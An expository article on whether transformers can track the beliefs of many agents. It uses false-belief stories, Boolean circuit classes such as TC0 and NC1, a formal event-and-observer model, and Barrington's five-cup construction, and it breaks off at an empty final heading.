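# Theoretical limits on transformers tracking the beliefs of many agents

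## Belief tests, transformers and circuit classes

A false-belief test checks whether someone can distinguish what is true from what another person thinks is true. The best-known version, which developmental psychologists have given to young children since the 1980s, is the Sally-Anne story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, the child has to say where she will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. A child who answers "the box" has given the marble's actual location instead of the place where Sally thinks it is.

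The same demand arises when a language model continues a story with several characters or negotiates with several parties. Adding a third person makes it easier to see what has to be tracked. Suppose Ben is in the room from the start, Anne leaves after moving the marble, and Ben then moves it again, to a drawer.

| Event | Who sees it | Where the marble is | Sally thinks | Anne thinks | Ben thinks |
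|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally puts the marble in the basket and leaves | Sally, Anne, Ben | basket | basket | basket | basket |
| Anne moves it to the box and leaves | Anne, Ben | box | basket | box | box |
| Ben moves it to the drawer | Ben | drawer | basket | box | drawer |

By the end, three people hold three different beliefs about one marble, and only Ben's is true. Anyone following the story has to keep a record of each person's belief and, after each event, update only the records of those who saw it.

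A first-order belief is a belief about the world, such as "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket." A nested belief is a belief about someone else's belief, such as "Anne thinks that Ben thinks the marble is in the box." Its order is the number of people in the chain, which is two here. Ben is right about the marble, but Anne is wrong about Ben because she had left before he opened the drawer. Determining what the three think about each other therefore requires records beyond the last row of the table.

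Whether a language model can keep all these records is partly an experimental question and partly a theoretical one, because a model's design limits what it can compute however it is trained. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes expressivity, which is what a model could compute with suitable internal settings, from trainability, which is whether training finds those settings. A model cannot learn what it cannot express, so the question of expressivity comes before the question of trainability.

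### What a transformer does

Essentially all large language models in use today are transformers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe the transformer as a stack of layers that all work on the same sequence. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. Each layer takes in and outputs one vector per token. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to predict the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one next-token prediction.

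Each layer does two jobs. The first is attention, which moves information between positions and works like a lookup over the earlier tokens. From each vector the layer computes a query (roughly, what this position needs), a key (what this position offers to others) and a value (the content it passes on). It compares the query at position i with the key at position j and turns the match into a weight:

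αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over every token m up to and including i, because a model that generates text cannot use later tokens. The layer adds up the values with these weights. If one key matches far better than the rest, nearly all the weight goes to that token, and the layer fetches a single item. For example, at the word "it", the layer could fetch the content stored at "marble". If all the keys match equally well, the layer gets the average of the values. Each layer runs several of these lookups, called attention heads, in parallel. The second job is a feed-forward step, which transforms each vector separately.

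A model's depth is its number of layers, which does not change with the input. Each layer handles all positions at once, so a longer story means more parallel work but no more sequential steps. Width is the size of the activations, the numbers that the model holds at each position. Kolaitis and Sengupta measure it by multiplying the number of attention heads, the length of the vectors and the bits of precision in each number. A wider model can hold more facts at each position, and a deeper one can perform more successive operations on them.

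A model can get around the fixed stack of layers by writing a chain of thought, which is text it produces before it answers. Each token it writes joins the input to the next forward pass, so later passes can build on earlier results. For example, a model that has written "Anne left before Ben opened the drawer" can use that line later instead of working it out again. The number of sequential steps then grows with the number of tokens written, but every token requires a full forward pass.

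### Circuits, size and depth

Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits to state exactly what a fixed number of layers can do. In *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes an ordinary algorithm as a step-by-step program and a circuit as fixed hardware. A circuit takes bits as input and passes them through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The wiring has no loops, so signals travel one way, from the inputs to an output gate that gives the answer.

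The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. A gate needs its inputs before it can produce its output, so gates along a path must run one after another, while gates that do not depend on each other can run at the same time. Depth therefore measures the time the circuit would need with unlimited parallel hardware.

A circuit can check whether 1,024 bits are all 1 using two-input AND gates. The first 512 gates check pairs of bits, the next 256 combine those results, and so on, for a size of 1,023 and a depth of 10. A single AND gate with 1,024 inputs does the same job at depth 1. The number of inputs allowed per gate therefore matters as much as the number of gates.

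Some tasks that look sequential can be solved in parallel. Imagine a story in which a lamp starts off and people press its switch at various points among other events. The lamp ends up on exactly when the number of presses is odd, which makes this an instance of what computer scientists call the parity problem. A human reader would probably update the lamp's state at every press, but a circuit can solve the problem without following the story in order if it has threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. On the first level, one gate tests whether there was at least one press, another whether there were at least two, and so on up to the length of the story, all at once. With exactly three presses, the first three gates output 1 and the others output 0. Three more levels of NOT, AND and OR gates check whether the run of 1s stops at an odd number, so four levels are enough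 for a story of any length. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in the early 1980s that without threshold gates, constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot solve parity unless their size grows faster than every polynomial.

Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for every length takes a family of circuits, one per length. If a designer may choose each circuit freely, the family can solve some problems that no computer program can. Strobl and colleagues give the example of problems whose inputs consist only of 1s. The answer then depends only on the input's length, so the designer can build the right answer into each circuit. Theorists rule this out by requiring uniformity, which means that one simple program must be able to describe every circuit in the family. The circuit classes below all carry this requirement.

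### Six complexity classes

A complexity class is a set of problems that some limited kind of machine can solve. "Polynomial" means that a quantity stays below some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. Each class in the table contains every class above it.

| Class | What solves its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates; AND and OR gates take any number of inputs | Does the word "marble" occur in this text? |
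| TC0 | The same circuits with threshold gates added | Is the lamp on after these switch presses? |
| NC1 | Polynomial-size circuits whose gates take at most two inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of n | Is this formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, with its values filled in, true? |
| L | Programs whose working memory grows only with the logarithm of n | Does a path join these two points in a network of two-way links? |
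| P | Programs whose running time is polynomial | Can this grammar generate this sentence? |
| PSPACE | Programs whose memory is polynomial, however long they run | Which player can force a win from this position in Hex, on a board of any size? |

TC0 matters most for transformers because, under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a single forward pass can compute only functions in TC0. The examples for the four classes from NC1 to PSPACE are each complete for their class, meaning that every other problem in the class can be translated into the example with little computation. If a complete problem turned out to belong to a smaller class, so would every other problem in the larger class.

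Only some of the gaps in this ladder have been proven. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, as the lamp example shows. L is strictly smaller than PSPACE by the space hierarchy theorem, under which a machine with substantially more memory can solve problems that one with less cannot. Since TC0 lies inside L, it is also strictly smaller than PSPACE. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) counts this theorem and its counterpart for time as the two most fundamental results on how extra resources expand what a machine can compute. Strobl and colleagues list one more problem that provably lies outside TC0, computing the permanent of a matrix, a result Eric Allender proved in 1999. To compute a permanent, one picks one entry from each row and column in every possible way, multiplies the entries in each pick, and adds up the products.

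Nobody has proved that TC0 differs from NC1, NC1 from L, L from P, or P from PSPACE, although at least one of the last two pairs must differ because L and PSPACE do. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that even TC0 and P might be the same class, though few researchers expect this. Strobl and colleagues describe the separation of TC0 from NC1 as widely believed, and *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (November 2026) still treats it as the standard conjecture. A proof is still far off because the methods that worked against AC0 run into the "natural proofs" barrier at TC0, an obstacle that Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich identified in the 1990s.

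AI-generated mathematics in 2026 has not closed these gaps either. In November Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. (NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and it lies between P and PSPACE.) The proof shows that circuits built from addition and multiplication need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this does not carry over to the traditional classes, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones and the proof supplies no technique for separating those classes. A proof that P differs from NP would also separate P from PSPACE, but whether P differs from NP was still open on December 3, when Fortnow returned to the question in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

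Negative results about transformers are therefore either unconditional or conditional. If a version of belief tracking is complete for PSPACE, no TC0 circuit solves it, and neither does a single forward pass that stays within TC0. If a version is complete for NC1, the same conclusion holds only if TC0 and NC1 differ, which is a reasonable assumption but has not been proved.

Complexity classes also describe how the resources a problem requires grow with its size, not how well a model performs at a given size. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), which applies them to questions about diagrams, notes that the theory predicts how a model's reasoning budget must scale as the diagrams grow, not what a particular model does with a diagram of size 36. A model may therefore have no difficulty with a problem outside TC0 when the problem appears in a short story. Transformers can also fail to learn a problem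 that is in TC0. David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer that solves parity, yet in experiments that Strobl and colleagues cite, trained transformers failed to learn it on strings of only 2 to 50 symbols.

### More people, or different events

One of the two ways to extend the marble story is to add people. Three people hold three first-order beliefs about where the marble is and six second-order beliefs, since each has a view of what the other two think. Ten people hold 10 first-order beliefs and 90 second-order ones. Each belief is another record to store, and to update when its owner sees something.

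The other way to vary the story is to keep the same characters and change the events. Every move in the table names the marble's new place. Suppose instead that the marble is under one of three identical cups and Ben swaps the cups two at a time. A reader who has lost track of the marble cannot locate it from the sentence "Ben swaps the first cup and the third." Or suppose the light is poor, so Anne cannot tell whether Ben moved the marble, and Ben cannot tell whether Anne was watching. Anne's record then has to hold several possibilities instead of one place, and so does Ben's record of what Anne thinks.

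State tracking means working out the final state of a world from its initial state and a sequence of events. According to *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, a language model usually reads a single event correctly but has difficulty composing many of them, because each state depends on every event before it. A model that follows several people's beliefs has to do this for every record it keeps. The limit may depend on the number of agents, if each added agent uses up some of the model's fixed width or depth. It may instead depend on the kind of event, in which case a model could follow a marble through a crowded room but lose track of it when it is shuffled among three cups.

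## A formal definition of tracking many agents' beliefs

Finding out whether the number of agents or the kind of event sets the limit requires a definition in which each can vary while the other stays fixed. The event-and-observer model below simplifies several published models that come close to this. Some of those models come from programs that generate or solve theory-of-mind tests, which test reasoning about other people's mental states, and others come from programming languages for agents that plan around each other's beliefs.

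### Events and observers

The model has four ingredients:

- a finite set S of world states, such as the five places where a ball might be;
- an initial state s₀;
- a sequence of events, each with a function fₜ that gives the new state for every possible old state;
- for each event, an observer set Oₜ, which contains the agents who witness it.

The true final state comes from applying all the functions in order:

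sₙ = fₙ(… f₂(f₁(s₀)) …)

So far, this is ordinary state tracking, and *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it the same way. We use the observer sets to define beliefs: an agent's belief is the state we get by starting from s₀ and applying, in order, only the events that the agent saw. If Ann saw only the first, second and fifth events, she believes the state is f₅(f₂(f₁(s₀))).

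*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses functions of this kind in ExploreToM, a program that generates test stories. The functions update the world and everyone's beliefs together. For example, when Beth leaves the kitchen, everyone in the kitchen comes to believe that she has gone, while everyone elsewhere still believes that she is there.

The definition rests on three assumptions. First, everyone knows the initial state and knows that the others know it. Second, the observers of an event see who else is observing it. Third, an agent who does not see an event presumes that nothing happened. *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (2015) adopts the second assumption for actions that change the world, and a general form of the third, in which beliefs stay the same unless something causes them to change. The third is the least realistic, since anyone who leaves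 a shell game for a minute would suspect that the cups had moved. But it makes the definition simpler, because each belief is then a single state instead of a list of possibilities.

The definition also takes the observer sets as given, but a reader has to work them out from the story. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, showed that readers' answers can depend heavily on this step. In one of their stories, an object is in a basket, Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, and Oliver then moves the object to another container. They asked 20 people where Ethan thinks the object is. The expected answer, the basket, was given by 80% when Oliver moved a hat to a box, but by only 20% when he moved an apple to a pantry. A pantry is usually in or near a kitchen, so most readers apparently counted Ethan among the observers.

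### A ball under five cups

Suppose a ball starts under the first of five identical cups in a row. Each event swaps the cups at two positions, and Ann, Bob and Cal see different swaps.

| Event | Who sees it | Where the ball is | Ann thinks | Bob thinks | Cal thinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ann, Bob, Cal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | Ann, Bob, Cal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Swap 2 and 3 | Ann, Bob | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
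| Swap 3 and 4 | Ann | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Swap 1 and 4 | Ann, Cal | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Ann sees everything, so she is right that the ball ends at position 1. Bob misses the last two swaps and thinks it is at 3. Cal sees the last swap, which moves the ball from 4 back to 1, but he thinks the ball is at 2, so he believes the swap exchanged two empty cups and left the ball where it was. Anyone tracking Cal's belief has to apply the swap to Cal's own record. Copying the ball's new position into the record of everyone who watched would give the wrong answer.

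### Nested beliefs and the one-way mirror

What Ann thinks Bob thinks depends on the events that she saw and knows he saw. Because observers see each other, these are the events that both of them saw. The same holds for longer chains, so what Ann thinks Bob thinks Cal thinks depends only on the events that all three saw. In the five-cup story, Ann and Bob both saw the first two swaps, so Ann correctly thinks that Bob thinks the ball is at 3.

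This rule has precedents. SymbolicToM, a program that Sclar and Kumar's team built in 2023, keeps a separate graph for every chain of characters up to a chosen length and updates it only when everyone in the chain witnesses the event. *TimeToM* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) numbers the moments of a story, lists the moments that each character perceives, and takes the overlap. A question about what John thinks Bob thinks then becomes a question about what Bob thinks, based only on the moments they both perceived. The full method raised GPT-4's accuracy on second-order questions from 65.5% to 94.5% on ToMi, a standard collection of computer-generated Sally-Anne stories. Not all of that gain comes from the overlap, because the method also has the language model write out what each character perceives.

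The rule depends on who is in the chain but not on their order, so what Ann thinks Bob thinks always equals what Bob thinks Ann thinks. Here, both are 3. Ann is right about Bob, but Bob is wrong about Ann, who thinks the ball is at 1. With Cal added to the chain, all six orderings of the three names give 2. For three people, seven records therefore cover every nested belief of any length: one for each person, one for each pair and one for the trio. For m people, the number is 2ᵐ − 1.

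Real beliefs can be less symmetrical, because one agent can watch a swap without another knowing. Suppose Bob watches the swap of 3 and 4 from behind a one-way mirror but still misses the last swap. He now thinks the ball is at 4, and since he saw Ann watching, he thinks that she thinks so too. Ann does not know he was there, so she still thinks that he thinks it is at 3. No single observer set for this swap gives all these answers. Including Bob wrongly gives 4 for Ann's view of his belief, while leaving him out wrongly gives 3 for his own belief.

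*Action Language mA∗ with Higher-Order Action Observability* (Buckingham, Scheutz and colleagues, 2024) identifies this error in mA∗, an existing language for describing what agents do and observe. In the paper's example, Sally leaves the room but secretly watches Anne move the marble to the box. Under the original rules of mA∗, Anne ends up believing that Sally believes the marble is in the box, although Anne has no idea that Sally was watching. The paper repairs the language by working out the observers separately in each situation that some agent considers possible, including the one Anne has in mind, where Sally is not watching.

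The cups example needs only a smaller repair. In addition to its true observer set, each event needs a list, for each observer, of the people that observer thinks are watching. What Ann thinks Bob believes then depends on the events that she saw and thinks he saw. The lists also cover the reverse case, included in ExploreToM's stories, where someone seems to be watching but is distracted by a phone. If Cal stands at the table during the swap of 2 and 3 but looks at his phone, he still thinks 2, while Ann thinks that he thinks 3. Third-order beliefs need further lists. For example, Bob knows that the mirror hides him, so he thinks that Ann thinks that he thinks 3.

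### Overwriting, permuting and ambiguous events

The result of an overwriting event does not depend on the earlier state. "Ben puts the ball under cup 3" is an overwriting event because the ball ends up under cup 3 wherever it was before. In a world with many objects, such an event overwrites only part of the state. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies put, remove and move operations, which are overwriting events as long as the text names the object and where it goes. If every event overwrites the ball's place, an agent's belief is the result of the last event the agent saw.

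A permuting event rearranges the current state, as a swap of two cups does. Its function is one-to-one, so two different states never lead to the same result. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the example of five people who each start with a coin, all dimes except Carl's, and trade in pairs. To find the odd coin, a reader generally has to combine the whole sequence of trades rather than use only the last trade.

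People who see the same overwriting event agree afterwards, whatever they believed before. A permuting event preserves any disagreement among the people who see it, because a one-to-one function maps different states to different states. Ann and Cal would still disagree about where the ball is after watching a thousand more swaps together. They would agree as soon as someone lifted the cup hiding the ball in front of them both, which for their beliefs works like an overwriting event.

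The wording of a story can determine which kind of event a reader has to track. In chess, "knight to f3" names the piece and its new square, whereas "g1 to f3" moves whatever piece is on g1. Merrill and colleagues prove that following a game is as hard as the hardest permuting problems when moves are written in the second notation, and note that the first may make it easier. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes swap instructions that name the items to be moved from those that name only the positions or people holding them.

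Some events neither overwrite nor permute the states. Tipping whatever is under cup 1 into cup 2 sends two different states to the same result, but it leaves a ball under cup 3 where it was. Overwriting and permuting are still the basic kinds of event. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) uses to analyse transformers, shows that any system with finitely many states breaks down into a cascade of simpler ones, in which every event permutes the states, resets them to a fixed one, or does nothing. In a cascade, what happens in one component can depend on the states of the components before it. *Effective Theories for Circuits and Automata* (2011) points out that the resetting components need only one elementary part, a two-state switch that an event can set either way or leave alone, while the permuting components need many different kinds of elementary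 part.

An ambiguous event is one where some agents cannot tell what happened or who saw it, so a single state may no longer be enough to represent an agent's belief. Suppose Cal thinks the ball is at 2 and sees someone swap cup 2 with a neighbour, but cannot see which neighbour. His record must now hold two places, 1 and 3, and each later event applies to both. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) gives a probabilistic version with three items, in which the first is swapped with either the second or the third. If the two swaps are equally likely, each resulting arrangement gets half the probability.

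Uncertainty about who was watching is harder to write down. If Ann cannot tell whether Bob saw the swap of 3 and 4, she thinks he either believes 3 or believes 4. This is different from thinking Bob is undecided between 3 and 4, but a list of places would be the same in both cases. Dynamic epistemic logic can express the difference. It is a formal system for describing how events change what agents know and believe, including about each other.

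### Recall, the true state and behaviour

Three other abilities are easy to confuse with belief tracking. One is recall, which means retrieving something the text states. "Where was the ball at the start?" is a recall question, and no later event affects the answer. Merrill and colleagues illustrate the difference between recall and tracking with short programs. One requires the reader to look up a single entry in a long list of bits. Another repeatedly reassigns the values of five variables, and the reader has to say what one of them holds at the end. A Sally-Anne story is close to recall because one sentence contains the answer, though picking the right sentence requires knowing who saw what.

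Tracking beliefs differs from tracking the true state only when someone misses something that matters. If every observer set contains everyone, each belief equals the true state, so a question about beliefs tests only whether a model can track the true state. In the five-cup story, a language model that followed only the ball would be right about Ann and wrong about Bob and Cal. For this reason, ExploreToM marks a question as "interesting" only if the answer depends on which person the question is about.

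The event-and-observer model cannot support inferences from behaviour to beliefs, because it contains no goals. If Cal lifts the second cup, he probably thinks the ball is there, but only if he wants the ball. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* when they gave GPT-4o a program-checked record of each story's events and states. In one story, Karen opens the fridge and then the microwave, sees chips inside and leaves them there. GPT-4o had a correct record of these events but concluded that she was looking for chips, although someone who sees an object and leaves it probably does not want it. Of 40 remaining errors inspected by hand, 27 were failures of reasoning from a correct record.

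### Consistent answers

Under this definition, the events and observer sets determine every belief, so how someone asks about a belief cannot change it. A language model that tracks beliefs consistently therefore gives the same answers whatever the order or wording of the questions. Order can matter in practice because an early mistake stays in the input and can affect later answers. The model's answers must also be consistent with each other. For example, the answer that Cal saw only the first and last swaps contradicts the answer that Cal thinks the ball is at 3.

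A model can be consistent without being correct, for example by always giving the ball's true position when asked what an agent believes. High accuracy does not guarantee consistency either. A system trained on ToMi answered about 92% of the original questions correctly, but its average accuracy fell by 54 points when Sclar and colleagues tested it on stories with the same structure and reworded sentences.

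Some tests score consistency directly. FANToM, which uses conversations that people join and leave, includes a measure that gives credit only if a model correctly answers every type of question about a conversation. Yi and colleagues point out that a model can score well on average and still fail this measure, for example by giving inconsistent answers about who knows what.

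## What one forward pass can compute

Under the event-and-observer definition, an agent's belief is the result of composing functions, one for each event the agent saw. If a language model answers a question about a belief without writing anything first, it has to compose them all in a single forward pass, with the same number of layers for ten events as for ten thousand. The most general limit comes from a theorem that places the forward pass in TC0, the class of problems that constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size can solve.

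### The TC0 theorem

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that uniform TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer that stores each of its numbers in O(log n) bits. Here n is the number of input tokens, and O(log n) means at most a fixed multiple of log n. This is enough bits to encode any position in the text (20 bits for a million tokens), so attention can still single out any token. But one vector can't hold a long text at this precision, so the model has to spread its work over many positions.

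The proof replaces each part of a layer with a circuit. The feed-forward step takes in one vector, which has c·log₂ n bits in total for some constant c. It therefore has only 2^(c·log₂ n) = nᶜ possible inputs, so a circuit can contain a table of all of them. One AND gate per possible input checks for a match, and one OR gate per output bit combines the matches for which that bit should be 1. Including the NOT gates at the bottom, the circuit needs only three levels, however complicated the function is. For the circuits to be uniform, a program with little memory must be able to fill in the table, so the theorem also requires the feed-forward step to be computable in O(log n) memory.

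In attention, another table can supply the match between the query at one position and the key at another, because the match depends on two short vectors. The layer then sums as many as n weighted values and divides by the sum of the weights. The circuit needs threshold gates for the addition, because adding n numbers includes counting, and threshold circuits can do it in constant depth. Dividing one short number by another takes one more table. A layer therefore becomes a circuit whose depth does not depend on n, and so does a stack of a fixed number of layers. The tables would be far too large to build, but TC0 only requires that their size be polynomial.

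The theorem depends on several assumptions, and relaxing them has different effects.

| Assumption | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| Each number has O(log n) bits | With a constant number of bits, the model is weaker. With polynomially many, it stays within TC0. |
| The number of layers is fixed | With about log n layers, a transformer can follow any sequence of events in a finite world. |
| The input can grow without limit | At any single length, the theorem rules nothing out. |
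| The model answers at once | If the model can read back its own text, the theorem no longer covers the whole computation. |

Merrill and colleagues point out that a model with a constant number of bits per number cannot spread its attention evenly over a long text, because the weight on each of the n tokens is 1/n, which eventually becomes too small to represent. David Chiang showed in *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) that transformers remain in uniform TC0 even with polynomially many bits per number. Earlier proofs that transformers can run any computer program assumed unlimited precision and arbitrarily powerful feed-forward steps.

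The assumption that inputs grow without bound matters most when applying the theorem to real models. Every real story has a finite length, and a large enough constant-depth circuit could store the answer to every story of that length. The theorem therefore does not give the length at which a particular model must fail.

### Why five cups are hard

The ball-and-cups game is an example of a word problem, in which you are given a sequence of elements of a group and must find their product. For five cups, the group is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the word problem for S₅ is NC1-complete. Therefore, if a fixed-depth threshold circuit could follow five cups through any number of swaps, it could solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

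Barrington's proof turns any logarithmic-depth circuit into a list of instructions for shuffling five cups. Each instruction reads one input bit and rearranges the cups according to its value. If the circuit outputs 0, the cups end up where they started. If the circuit outputs 1, the shuffle as a whole applies a fixed rearrangement σ, which moves the cup in position 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1.

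A circuit that just outputs an input bit needs only one instruction, which is to apply σ if the bit is 1. To negate a circuit, we add σ in reverse at the end of its list. The cups then return to their starting places when the original circuit outputs 1 and undergo σ in reverse when it outputs 0. The reverse of σ is also a cycle through all five positions, so renumbering the positions turns it into σ.

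The AND gate uses a second cycle, τ, which moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. Suppose one list performs σ when a condition f is true and another performs τ when g is true. To compute f AND g, we run the first list, then the second, then the first in reverse, then the second in reverse.

| f | g | What happens to the cups | Ball that starts in position 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | nothing | 1 |
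| true | false | σ, then σ in reverse | 1 |
| false | true | τ, then τ in reverse | 1 |
| true | true | σ, τ, σ in reverse, τ in reverse | 3 |

In the last row, the ball goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, then to 5 and then to 3. The four rearrangements don't cancel because their order matters. Their combined effect is again a cycle through all five positions, so after renumbering it can be the input to another gate. OR gates need no separate treatment because they can be built from AND and NOT gates.

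The list for an AND gate contains each of its input lists twice, so each level of the circuit makes the list at most four times longer. A circuit of depth k·log₂ n gives a list of at most 4^(k·log₂ n) = n²ᵏ instructions, which is polynomial. The position of a single ball determines the answer, so following one ball is as hard as following all five cups. The problem is just as hard if the story contains only swaps of two cups, because at most four swaps produce any rearrangement of five.

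Combined with the TC0 theorem, this means that no transformer with a fixed number of layers and O(log n) precision can follow the ball through sequences of every length, unless TC0 = NC1.

A model that is right on most sequences, but not all, would contradict the same conjecture. Suppose a model gives the ball's position correctly for 60% of random sequences of rearrangements, at every length. Any particular sequence can be disguised as a random one. After each event except the last, we insert a random rearrangement and then its reverse, which together change nothing. After the last event, we insert only a random rearrangement. We then merge each event with the inserted rearrangements next to it. Every merged event is uniformly random, and the result differs from the true one only by the last random rearrangement, which is easy to undo. Running the model on many disguised copies and taking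 the most common answer therefore gives the true position almost every time. These steps take constant depth, so such a model would put NC1 inside non-uniform TC0. The result is non-uniform because the designer has to fix the random choices in advance.

### Why three or four cups are easier

With three cups, the ball's final position is a sum. Number the positions 0, 1 and 2, and calculate modulo 3, so that 3 counts as 0 and −1 counts as 2. Swapping positions a and b moves a ball at x to a + b − x. For example, swapping 0 and 1 sends 0 to 1, 1 to 0, and 2 to 1 − 2 = −1, which is 2 again. If s₁, s₂, …, sₙ are the sums of the swapped positions, the ball ends at

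xₙ = sₙ − sₙ₋₁ + sₙ₋₂ − … ± s₁ ∓ x₀

with the signs alternating throughout. Suppose the ball starts at 0 and the swaps are 0 with 1, 1 with 2, and 0 with 2. The sums are 1, 0 and 2 modulo 3, so the ball ends at 2 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 3, which is position 0. Threshold circuits can add these numbers without following the swaps in order, just as they can count the presses of a light switch.

Tracking four cups requires another round of counting. There are three ways to split four positions into two pairs: 12 and 34, 13 and 24, or 14 and 23. Each swap exchanges two of these pairings and leaves the third unchanged, so tracking the pairings is the same problem as tracking three cups. Once a circuit has computed how the pairings are arranged after every event, only four arrangements of the cups remain possible. The rearrangements that lead from one of these to another give the same result in any order,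 so the circuit can find the right one by counting.

A group is solvable if it breaks down in this way into a finite number of stages, and order does not matter within any of them. S₃ and S₄ are solvable, but S₅ is not. Half of the rearrangements in S₅, those made from an even number of swaps, form a smaller group called A₅. Order still matters in A₅, and A₅ does not break down any further.

Solvability also stops Barrington's construction. His AND gate works because the leftover from combining σ, τ and their reverses is never trivial, so the next gate can use it. With three cups, this leftover is always a rotation of the three positions. Two rotations and their reverses cancel completely, so nothing is left at the second level. With four cups, nothing is left at the third level. His theorem covers every finite group that is not solvable, while *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* proves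 that transformers can simulate the solvable cases with a number of layers that does not depend on sequence length.

### Chess, code and trained models

Merrill and colleagues show that the five-cup problem also appears in chess and code. For chess, they use a notation that names only squares, and they place a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8 to e8. Each rearrangement of five objects becomes a fixed series of moves that rearranges the five pieces in the same way, so determining whether the rook ends up back on a8 answers a question about S₅. For code, they use a Python program that starts with the list [0, 0, 1, 0, 0] and repeatedly swaps two of its entries. Predicting where the 1 ends up is the same as following a ball under five cups.

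Their paper is mainly about the state-space model, an alternative to the transformer that updates a running summary of the text at every token. In widely used versions, including Mamba, the updates are simple enough for a threshold circuit to combine them all in parallel. These models therefore also lie within TC0, even though a running summary seems well suited to state tracking. Merrill and Sabharwal had already argued that any architecture that parallelizes as well as the transformer will have similar limits, so the parallelism that makes large-scale training practical also restricts what a model can compute.

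Merrill and colleagues tested the theory by training models to multiply sequences of elements from three groups. Each group has 60 elements, so group size could not explain differences in the results. The first is addition modulo 60, where order does not matter. The second is a solvable group where order does matter. The third is A₅. On A₅, transformers and standard state-space models needed more layers as the sequences grew longer. An ordinary recurrent network, which processes tokens one at a time and puts no such restriction on its updates, needed only one layer. So did a state-space model slightly modified so that each token determines how the old summary is transformed.

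Transformers and standard state-space models also did worse than recurrent networks on the easier problems. Those problems are in TC0, so these failures probably come from training rather than from a limit on what the models can compute. Training may also explain some of the difficulty with A₅, and the experiment alone cannot separate its effect from that of the TC0 limit.

### Letting depth grow with the logarithm of the length

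Reading the events in order takes n steps, but composing them can take fewer. Composition is associative, so (f₃ ∘ f₂) ∘ f₁ equals f₃ ∘ (f₂ ∘ f₁), and a circuit can group the events in any way that keeps their order. For eight swaps, it can combine the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time. That leaves four rearrangements, then two, then one. This balanced tree takes three rounds for 8 events, 10 for about a thousand and 20 for about a million.

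Each step combines two of the 120 rearrangements, so a fixed-size circuit can look up the result. The whole tree therefore has depth proportional to log n, so the five-cup problem is in NC1. Together with NC1-hardness, this makes the problem NC1-complete.

A transformer can carry out a version of this tree. At the start, each position stores the rearrangement for its own event. In the first round, each position combines its rearrangement with the one stored one place earlier. The distance doubles in each later round. After k rounds, each position stores the combined effect of the last 2ᵏ events, or of all the events so far if there are fewer. Each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions, so this works in models that generate text. The method also gives the state after every event. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* uses a construction of this kind to show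 that depth of order log n is enough for any system with finitely many states.

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a transformer can do this by repeating the same block of layers about log n times, so it does not need different settings for each round. Such a model can recognize any regular language, meaning any set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can check. This includes tracking the state of a finite world. The model can also decide whether a path connects two points in a network. Under the usual conjectures, no fixed-depth transformer can do either for inputs of every length. Adding width is a poor substitute for adding depth, because the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial. Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on regular languages and found that the depth needed matched the prediction.

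The depth required grows only with the logarithm of the number of events. If each round took two layers, 40 layers would be enough for 2²⁰ events, or about a million. A model with dozens of layers therefore has enough depth, in principle, to follow five cups through any story a person would write. But training would have to find this construction, and the model would have to use much of its depth for it.

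### A lower bound without a conjecture

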